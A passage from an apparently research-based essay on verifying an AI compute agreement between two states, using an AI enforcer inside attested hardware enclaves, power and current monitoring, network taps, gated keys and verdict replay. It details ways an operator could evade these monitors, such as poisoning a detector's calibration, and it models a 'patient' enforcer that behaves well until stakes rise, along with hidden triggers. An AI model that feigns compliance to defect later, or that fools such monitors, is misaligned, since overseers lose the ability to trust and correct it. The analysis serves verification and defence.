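*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says researchers still have to establish how secure existing enclaves are, and warns that using them for governance would make them much more attractive targets. Petrie and Aarne think enclave software could serve as a stopgap between states while better hardware is developed, backed by tamper evidence, other sensors and intelligence agencies looking for cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out sovereignty, so a favourable rating wouldn't show that a state would accept a rival's chips.

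The optimists don't claim that today's products are good enough. Gloria Z sees the many security flaws as fixable and expects commercial demand to pay for much of the work. But she lists the vendors' control of chip keys among the problems that have no settled design, and calls it her biggest question. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

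Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's firmware more transparent, is more sceptical. The forum post quotes her view that trying to remove the need to trust the host is a mistake, since "no security layer has ever been bulletproof". She thinks the real value of confidential computing is to make it too costly to force a cloud company to disclose its customers' data. A company that secretly stole from customers would risk its whole business if one employee talked. That deters Google, but A has no customers to lose, and its employees may face prison for talking.

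Some proposals avoid a shared chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a data centre's network cables and records the traffic for later checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires chips to be switched off if verification can't give enough assurance, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off. A and B could adopt the same rule for the machines that E watches. A would then lose computing time after a doubtful report until inspectors had visited.

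Petrie and colleagues also suggest having AI systems write the verification software quickly, and spending at least as much computing power on other AI systems that look for flaws in it. This could help because engineers can confirm a flaw once a system reports it. But they can't confirm that the system reported every flaw it found, so each state would need to run its own systems.

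## Can a report show that nothing else is running?

An attestation report covers only the enclave that produced it, even if both states trust the chips and the companies behind them. The hypervisor on A's server can start a second, unreported confidential virtual machine beside E's, and B's next report on E will still be correct.

The harm depends on what A runs there. With a second copy of E, A could test doctored logs until one passed, then submit that log to the real E. With an altered version of E, A could produce verdicts in its own favor, but B would reject them because they would lack the approved machine's signature. An undeclared training run is worse, because it is the breach E is meant to detect. E works from A's logs, so if the hidden run leaves no trace in them, E will report that A has complied.

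A verifier can keep an operator from getting a second usable copy of a model if the weights stay encrypted and only approved enclaves receive the key. This doesn't work if the operator built the model, because it already has the weights. Hidden training is harder to prevent, since it could happen on any chip in the building.

### How much A needs to hide

Gloria Z says that declarations of AI work have to be accurate, comply with the rules and be complete. Completeness means an upper limit on the computing that the declarations leave out, and her example shows how tight the limit has to be. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, does 10^19 in total. If A hides 1% of that, the hidden part does 10^17 a second. The strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is 10^24 operations, and the hidden part would reach it in

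10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the estimate very rough, but warns that the margin for error is narrow. Under the same assumptions, B would have to account for about 99.7% of the data centre's capacity to rule out such a run over a whole year.

To prove that it trained nothing forbidden, A would have to show what its chips were doing instead. In what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, A collects a signed receipt for every workload, and the receipts have to add up to the data centre's total capacity. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they do more operations than the workload needs, and A could hide other work in the difference. Limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips avoids this problem, because a group with slow enough links can't take part in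 a large training run, whatever else it is doing.

### Reports and counters from every chip

B could demand a report from every chip in the building and treat a missing report as a breach. That would catch a server that runs no approved software, but not an extra virtual machine running alongside an approved one that reports normally. Gloria Z calls this difference between reporting on one deployment and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan".

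On a single server, B could rule out extra virtual machines by having measured boot cover the hypervisor too. Both states would read the hypervisor's source code and approve a version that refuses to start any virtual machine not on their list. But B would then have to trust the hypervisor, which confidential virtual machines were supposed to avoid. A flaw in it would let A start an extra machine.

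A's chips could also count their own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Ansari notes that they exist for debugging and that software can reach them through the firmware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each using up a licensed allowance as the chip computes. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. However, Ansari found no working prototype of any on-chip meter and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one.

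Precise counters could also expose A's secrets. Gloria Z mentions attacks that recovered secrets from confidential virtual machines by reading the processor's performance counters.

### What a power meter can show

A power meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on A's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so B could try to estimate how much computing A did from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on NVIDIA A100 GPUs when the operator is trying to cheat.

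The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies, and A controls most of what makes it vary. For 16-bit arithmetic it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. B has to allow for the expensive case. If A's declared work is actually the cheap kind, A saves 1.09 picojoules on each operation and can spend them on hidden 8-bit operations that cost as little as 0.51. So each declared operation gives cover for about 2.14 hidden ones. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power gives cover for a little more, but the hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the most A can hide is the smaller of

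2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The factor of 2 is there because the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two expressions are equal at *h* = 0.42, where A can hide 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do by running at 16 bits for the whole period.

That figure is a worst case, and perhaps no single schedule reaches it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran cheating schedules that used the same total energy as honest ones, and the most effective hid 41% of a chip's capacity.

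B can lower the limit if it knows more than the meter reading. The last column below shows how long A would need to reach 10^24 operations if the same limit held for all 10,000 GPUs in Gloria Z's example. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and don't claim that the limit would hold for all 10,000.

| What B knows or assumes, each row adding to the one above | Most that A can hide | Days to 10^24 |
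|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 116% | 1 |
| B reran the declared work and knows the clock speed of A's chips | 34% | 3.4 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads that the team measured | 7.1% | 16 |
| The chips had a program loaded throughout | 5.9% | 20 |

Even the last row is far from the 0.3% that B needs. The second row also depends on knowing the clock speed, which no inspector can currently observe reliably, and rerunning the work hardly helps without it.

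Power draw may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that serving users doesn't produce. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and tracked this rhythm as it drifted. In five-minute recordings, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. An operator who varied the work in each step as much as possible could hide up to 73% of the recordings, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

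These results are encouraging for a cap on very large runs. However, the simulated training run took 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and the innocent data centre it was compared with already contained four small training runs at 1.25% each, so a hidden run using 1% of the capacity would look like normal background activity.

### A probe on E's own machine

E's machine is an easier case than the whole building because it does only a few kinds of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 GPU and recorded the chip's declared work of reading prompts, generating text and idling. He fitted a detector to those recordings alone to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188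 episodes in which training alternated with text generation, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

A could defeat this check by running some training while B was recording the declared work, because the detector uses part of those recordings to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, the detector completely missed a training process that ran alongside text generation. It raised no extra false alarms, so B would have seen nothing wrong. Testing the detector on ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that.

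B's inspectors would therefore have to make sure that A runs nothing else during the recording, and test the detector on both ordinary and disguised training. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights, and his simulated cheater didn't adapt to the detector, whereas a government would.

### Watching the cables

A large training run needs its servers to exchange data constantly, so network taps could provide evidence of one even though they don't measure computing directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the traffic between servers. Tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult.

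The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sits on the cables that leave the building. It hashes everything that passes, and A has to keep the original data in case B asks for it. If A misreports 0.1% of the records, B has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record by checking 3,200 at random. These checks could catch A sending out the results of a hidden run, but they could miss the run itself. The gateway is so far only a design, and it relies on guards to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

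### Timed challenges and reruns

B could also test whether a GPU's memory holds the declared weights. Suppose a GPU can read its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second but fetch data from the rest of the server at only 60. B sends a random number and asks for a digest of 60 gigabytes of weights mixed with that number. Reading the weights takes 0.02 seconds if they are in the GPU's memory and one second if they aren't, so B can tell the difference even from another continent.

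If B sent its challenges at fixed times, A could move the weights out, do other work and move them back just before the next challenge. Random timing prevents this. A small hidden program might still fit in the memory the weights leave free. B could fill most of that memory with random data and test for it in the same way, but not all of it, because E needs some room to work in.

Monfared and colleagues test such memory challenges, along with puzzles that keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy, so that a slow answer suggests the chip is also doing something else. They describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof. An undeclared GPU could also answer in place of the declared one, although A could already use that spare chip for hidden work.

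Before E starts, B might want proof that the machine's memory contains nothing else. In some software protocols, a device erases its memory and returns a proof that it did so. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested these protocols for cheap internet-connected devices and found them feasible, though slow devices may take several seconds. This result may not carry over to GPUs, which have far more memory.

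Recomputation checks whether A's declarations are true. B picks some declared workloads at random, and an enclave reruns them on A's data to see whether they give the declared results and need as much computing as A claimed. If 1% of the records are invented, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Exaggerating every record by 1% would be harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation differed by 2% to 3% between A100s of the same model, so the exaggeration could pass for normal variation if B judged by energy. According to Gloria Z, researchers have tried enclave-based checks of this kind with a small model, but nobody has tested them with frontier models in normal service.

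Gloria Z still lists completeness as a problem with no settled design. She hopes the methods together could give a tight enough limit, since A would have to keep its false figures consistent across all of them. But the methods only work on data centres that B knows about. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, which is more likely to work for a huge site than for a few racks in an office basement.

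### Enclaves keep inspectors out too

An enclave hides its memory from whoever runs the machine and also from B's inspectors. If A trained a forbidden model inside an enclave, inspectors with access to the building and full control of the server would still see only encrypted memory. They could try a physical attack like TEE.fail, but if the attack worked, A could use it on E.

Gloria Z proposes making logging part of the measured software. The approved program records how much computing each workload uses and regularly adds a summary to a transparency log, so B can learn how much A computed without seeing A's data. If A removes the logging, the program's digest changes and B rejects the report. The program should also make numbered entries when it is idle, so that B notices if A switches it off or blocks its messages.

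The logging covers only machines that run the approved software, so the agreement would need a rule for the others. The simplest rule is to ban any enclave that B can't check. A would probably object, because it has military work that it doesn't want to log at all. Sensors outside the chip wouldn't satisfy A either, because a probe that reveals hidden training might also reveal legitimate secrets. Researchers have worked out a model's design from a GPU's magnetic signals.

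The two states could agree to exempt a few machines and count their full capacity as hidden. In Gloria Z's example, however, 32 GPUs running at full speed would pass 10^24 operations within a year, so with eight GPUs per server, A could exempt only three servers.

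## Does a fixed identity let trust in an enforcer build up?

States usually come to rely on each other through repeated dealings, but governments change and inspectors retire, so the people who earned the trust are often gone by the time it matters. E can stay the same if the two states vet one version thoroughly and lock it. It would then judge case 500 with the same weights it used for case 1, so every test, audit and correct verdict would be evidence about the same system. B could begin by relying on E for small matters while that evidence accumulates.

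This is the best case for attestation as an answer to the circularity problem. It requires a lock, because a report lets B detect a change but doesn't stop the changed system from acting.

### A key that only the approved version receives

The states can make E's power depend on its identity. The machines that carry out E's orders, such as the power controllers in A's data centre, would obey only orders signed with one particular key, and only the approved version of E would ever receive that key. Cloud companies already offer this mechanism, attestation-gated key release, mainly to protect customers' data. For E it would work like this:

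1. The states write a release policy, which lists the measurements that E's machine must report, including those of the program, the weights, the settings and the firmware.
2. A key server stores the signing key with the policy attached.
3. When E's machine starts, the enclave generates a temporary key pair and puts the public half in its attestation report.
4. A verifier checks the report, and the key server compares the measurements with the policy.
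5. If they match, the server encrypts the signing key to the temporary public key and sends it. A's technicians can copy the message but can't read it.
6. E's program signs orders with the key. The key exists only in the enclave's memory, so after a restart the machine has to pass the whole check again.

The policy has to be specific. The example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires an AMD confidential virtual machine that meets Azure's compliance rules, but it doesn't name any program. Under that policy, any software running in such a machine could get the key if it had permission to request it. AWS lets customers tie a key to the measurements of a particular enclave image, which is closer to what B needs.

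Key release also requires trusting whoever administers it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing doesn't protect against. If A ran the key server, A could give itself the key.

The two states can avoid this if each holds half of the secret. Each generates a random number and runs its own key server, which releases the number only to a version of E that the state has approved. The enclave collects both numbers and derives the signing key from them. When it first starts, it publishes the matching public key, which engineers from both states install in the controllers. Neither state has the whole signing key, so neither can forge an order.

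Someone who can read E's memory could still steal the key, as the physical attacks on enclaves showed. A can also withhold its half, but that gives it little new power, since it could already unplug the machine.

### Both states approve each change

Software needs repairs, so the lock must allow changes that both states accept. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system with this kind of joint control, built by Microsoft researchers and their collaborators. It runs databases and ledgers for groups of organisations that don't trust each other or the cloud company that hosts the machines.

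A member who wants to change the code proposes the new version's measurement, and the other members vote. By default a proposal needs a strict majority, which for two members means both. If the proposal passes, the system adds the measurement to its list of approved versions. A new machine running that version can join, but it receives the service's secret keys only after its attestation report passes. The system records every proposal and vote, with signatures, in a ledger that outsiders can audit.

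Members can vote to change the voting rules themselves. If A and B invited eight neutral countries to join, six of the ten members could approve a version of E that B had rejected. Howard and colleagues note that the rules can give the main parties a veto, and B should insist on a veto that also covers changes to the rules.

A vote shows that B agreed to an update, but B may not have understood it. If the new version contained a hidden line that sent out the signing key, that version would still receive the key, because both states had approved it. B therefore has to review every update as carefully as it reviewed the original. The states should also create a new key for each version and have the controllers reject the old one, so that A can't go back to an earlier version with a known flaw.

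An operator may also just not install an update. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that all approvers, probably major states, sign each update, and that the update expire after, say, three months unless a majority extends it. Aarne and Petrie point out that an operator could still ignore a new rule until the old approval ran out. With E, the states could shorten this delay to a day by making the machine collect its key every morning.

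With only two approvers, expiry dates let either state end the arrangement by refusing to renew, and the state most likely to refuse is the one that wants to break the cap. The agreement would therefore have to treat a refusal as seriously as a breach. Third countries also have a problem with secret updates. A signature proves that the approvers signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving they didn't sign another in secret would probably take evidence from every device that holds a signing key.

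### Replaying a disputed verdict

A fixed version also lets the states settle some disputes by rerunning a case. Suppose E clears A, and B suspects that someone tampered with the GPU's memory that day. A gives the original log to a second attested machine, which checks it against the digest in the signed record and runs the same version of E on it. If the two answers match exactly, the recorded weights do produce that verdict from that log.

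The states could then change one line of the log and run it again to find out what the verdict depended on. This lets B study E's judgement on real cases instead of invented ones. However, a rigged E would give the same wrong answer every time, so a successful replay doesn't show that the verdict was right.

Replay works only if the computation is repeatable, and for language models it often isn't. The program can deal with the randomness in E's choice of words by recording the random seed or always choosing the most likely word. Rounding is a harder problem because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds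 thousands of numbers at a time in an order that depends on how it divides the work. The resulting differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of this variation to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and as the number of requests changes, so does the order of the additions. The company wrote replacement routines that don't depend on batch size and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights. Throughput fell by about 61.5%. E handles one case a week, so it would have enough time even if each verdict took 2.6 times as long. E also has no other users, so its program can handle one case at a time and keep the batch size constant.

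*LLM-42* (2026) describes an approach with less overhead for busy servers. The server generates text in the usual fast way, checks it against a computation done in a fixed order, and goes back to redo anything that doesn't match.

Differences in hardware are a bigger obstacle. According to *DiFR* (2025), if the model, software and type of chip are all the same, a verifier can rerun the model and require an exact match. For mixed hardware, *DiFR* predicts that verifiers will still need statistical checks that tolerate small differences, which would give A as much room to hide small changes as checks of training do. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of NVIDIA chips, but only for the linear layers, which are one part of the model's computation.

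The simplest solution for A and B is to buy spare machines of the same model and keep them until the agreement ends. A also has to keep every log, so the agreement should count a missing log as a failed replay.

### What the lock adds to B's confidence

Let *a* be the chance that the vetted weights are aligned with the agreement, and let *s* now be the chance that A's machine is running something else. The earlier calculation allowed that a substitute might happen to be fair. If B cautiously assumes that it never is, then

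Pr(B is relying on an aligned enforcer) ≈ *a*(1 − *s*)

*a* is hard to estimate because nobody can read a model's rules in its weights. These figures are therefore only illustrative. If *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.3 without hardware, then *a* × (1 − *s*) is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If attestation, gated keys and joint approval cut *s* to 0.02, the result rises to 0.6 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59.

At 0.42, relying on E is worthwhile for B only if the possible loss is less than about 0.7 times the gain. At 0.59, the limit is about 1.4 times the gain. Cutting *s* from 0.02 to zero would add only 0.01, because the result cannot exceed *a*. If the possible loss is nine times the gain, B needs *a* to be at least 0.92 even with the better hardware. Replay, testing and experience can all change B's estimate of *a*, and the lock was meant to make experience useful.

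### What a clean record adds

Suppose E has a fixed chance *f* of failing in each case. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives about 3/*n*. So after 300 cases without a failure, B can say with 95% confidence that E fails less than 1% of the time.

At one case a week, 300 cases take nearly six years. After one year the limit is only about 6%.

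Even this is too generous, because B has to know that the verdicts were right. In a week when A complied, an E that always answers "complied" would also be right. B can test whether E will expose A only in cases where A broke the agreement and B later learned of it from another source, such as a satellite or a defector. If 15 of the 300 cases were like that, the limit on the rate of missed breaches is 3/15, or 20%. If E deters A from ever cheating, there will be no such cases, so B will learn almost nothing about the behaviour it most cares about.

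The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. That fails if E is waiting for a better moment. Suppose B thinks that there is a 60% chance that E is fair, a 20% chance that it is careless and fails in 5% of cases, and a 20% chance that it is patient, meaning that it behaves perfectly until something important is at stake. Suppose too that B can check every verdict and that all the cases so far have been routine. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

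| Clean cases so far | Fair | Careless | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| 100 | 75% | 0.1% | 25% |

Trust builds up at first. After 100 cases, *a* has risen from 0.6 to 0.75, and with *s* at 0.02, B's overall confidence has risen from 0.59 to 0.73. Confidence then stops rising because a fair E and a patient one produce the same record, so even a thousand more cases wouldn't help B tell them apart. The patient E is also more likely than it was at the start, because the record has ruled out the careless one.

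B can make it harder for E to enforce faithfully for a while and then defect. If E starts every case with an empty memory, which is also the defence against planted notes, it cannot count its past verdicts. It would then have to rely on details of the case itself to decide when to defect, perhaps a date or the size of a breach. B can test for this by running its own copy of E on invented cases with such details, although E may recognise them as tests.

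Updates undo part of this progress. Strictly, the count goes back to zero with each new version, since the old record belongs to different software. If the states updated E every three months, each version would handle about 13 cases, and 13 clean cases show only that the failure rate is below about 21%. B might reasonably keep relying on the old record after a repair to the network driver, but not after a change of weights. Replay helps, because the states can run every stored case on the new version and examine any verdict that changes. But it would miss a hidden trigger that didn't appear in the old cases.

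Leaving E unchanged also has drawbacks. A frozen model has no information about chips and training methods invented after its training ended, so it will slowly get worse at recognising breaches. Meanwhile, A can keep looking for logs that fool it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* that open models allow adversaries to construct such inputs efficiently offline. This applies to E if A has a copy. E's performance in early cases therefore becomes a weaker guide to its performance in later ones, even though E hasn't changed.

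### Models as go-betweens

Engineers have begun to build something close to E for businesses. Shumailov and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed using a model as a trusted third party between people who won't show each other their data. In one of their examples, a regulator and a company agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted answers, "YES" and "NO". The model reads the company's code and reports whether the code mishandles private data, and the regulator sees only the answer.

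Shumailov and colleagues' design requires a model that keeps nothing between uses, fixed rules on what goes in and out, and a way for users to verify both. It also requires a capable model aligned with what all the parties expect. They assume that somebody has already vetted the model for backdoors, and say that all these properties are only partly achievable today. Their one experiment shows why capability matters. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was right only 35% of the time when it checked whether solutions to a map-colouring puzzle were valid. It did better at writing code to check the solutions, which suggests using ordinary code for whatever the states can define precisely.

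Duddu and He (2026) built a working prototype of the idea in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. The prototype runs in an Intel confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. They tested it on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and answering questions from a private database.

Their main concern was that a model can reveal secrets in its answers even when nobody can read its memory. To counter this, they trained the model to resist while an automated attacker altered its internal activations to make it leak. They also had another model check every answer, and a rewriting step removed anything it flagged. The table shows the results for questions about a private document. The leak columns give the share of answers that revealed protected information when someone was trying to extract it.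 The score measures how closely the answers to ordinary questions match the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Leaks, unprotected | Leaks after training | Leaks with the filter too | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 12% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Like E's program, the enclave signs a record of each answer with a key authenticated by its attestation report. Signing adds at most 0.014% to the running time on the first two tasks. Filtering is slower. Answering takes two or three seconds, checking the answer another 8.6, and rewriting a flagged answer about 29 more. The enclave also pads every answer to the same length, because the time a model takes could otherwise reveal something about the private data.

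These results concern secrecy, so they would interest A more than B. They are probably optimistic. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether the filtered answers still leaked, so it may have missed the same leaks twice. The attacks came from a short list of techniques, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion weights. The tests counted only secrets that an automatic tool had already labelled, and Duddu and He acknowledge that the true leakage is therefore higher. They also acknowledge that their guarantees are empirical, not mathematical.

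The stated assumptions matter more for B. All parties trust the chip's manufacturer, and attacks through side effects such as timing or power use are out of scope, apart from the few that the design blocks. The possible attackers are the system's users and the server's owner. The threat model does not include the possibility that the go-between itself might take sides. The prototype can thus lower *s*, but its design assumes a high *a*.

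In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) model an inventor and an investor who each send an AI agent to bargain inside an enclave. If the agents reach no deal, the enclave deletes everything, so the inventor's agent can reveal the whole idea. This is safe only if the enclave's providers expect to lose more from getting caught than they could gain by stealing the idea. That may be true of a company, but it is doubtful for one acting on a government's orders.

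Real agents may not behave as the theory assumes. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor's agent and varied the evidence each model received about whether it was in an enclave. They measured how much each model revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no enclave and 0.45 when it said there was. When the agent could also call a tool that reported a valid attestation, the average was 0.47, with some models revealing much more and others much less. When the tool reported a failed attestation, every model revealed less and the average fell to 0.09.

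The attestation was simulated, and revealing more is only an indirect sign that a model feels safe. But the models responded to an unsupported sentence in the prompt almost as strongly as to a passed check. So for E, the check belongs in the measured program, which should refuse to show E any log until the check has passed. Otherwise A could run E on an ordinary machine and tell it that the machine was secure.

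Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents that make mistakes by capping how much the buyer's agent can spend and letting the seller's agent reject a bad offer. In their model, this preserves most of the benefit even when errors are common. A and B can likewise limit what depends on E. Restricting E to milder orders, such as a three-day pause instead of a permanent shutdown, protects A. B's main risk is a breach that E hides, so B needs a limit on how long a "complied" verdict stands before human inspectors have to confirm it. At a confidence of 0.73, relying on E makes sense for B only if the possible loss is less than about 2.8 times the gain. More frequent inspections could bring the loss below that threshold even if E is no more trustworthy.
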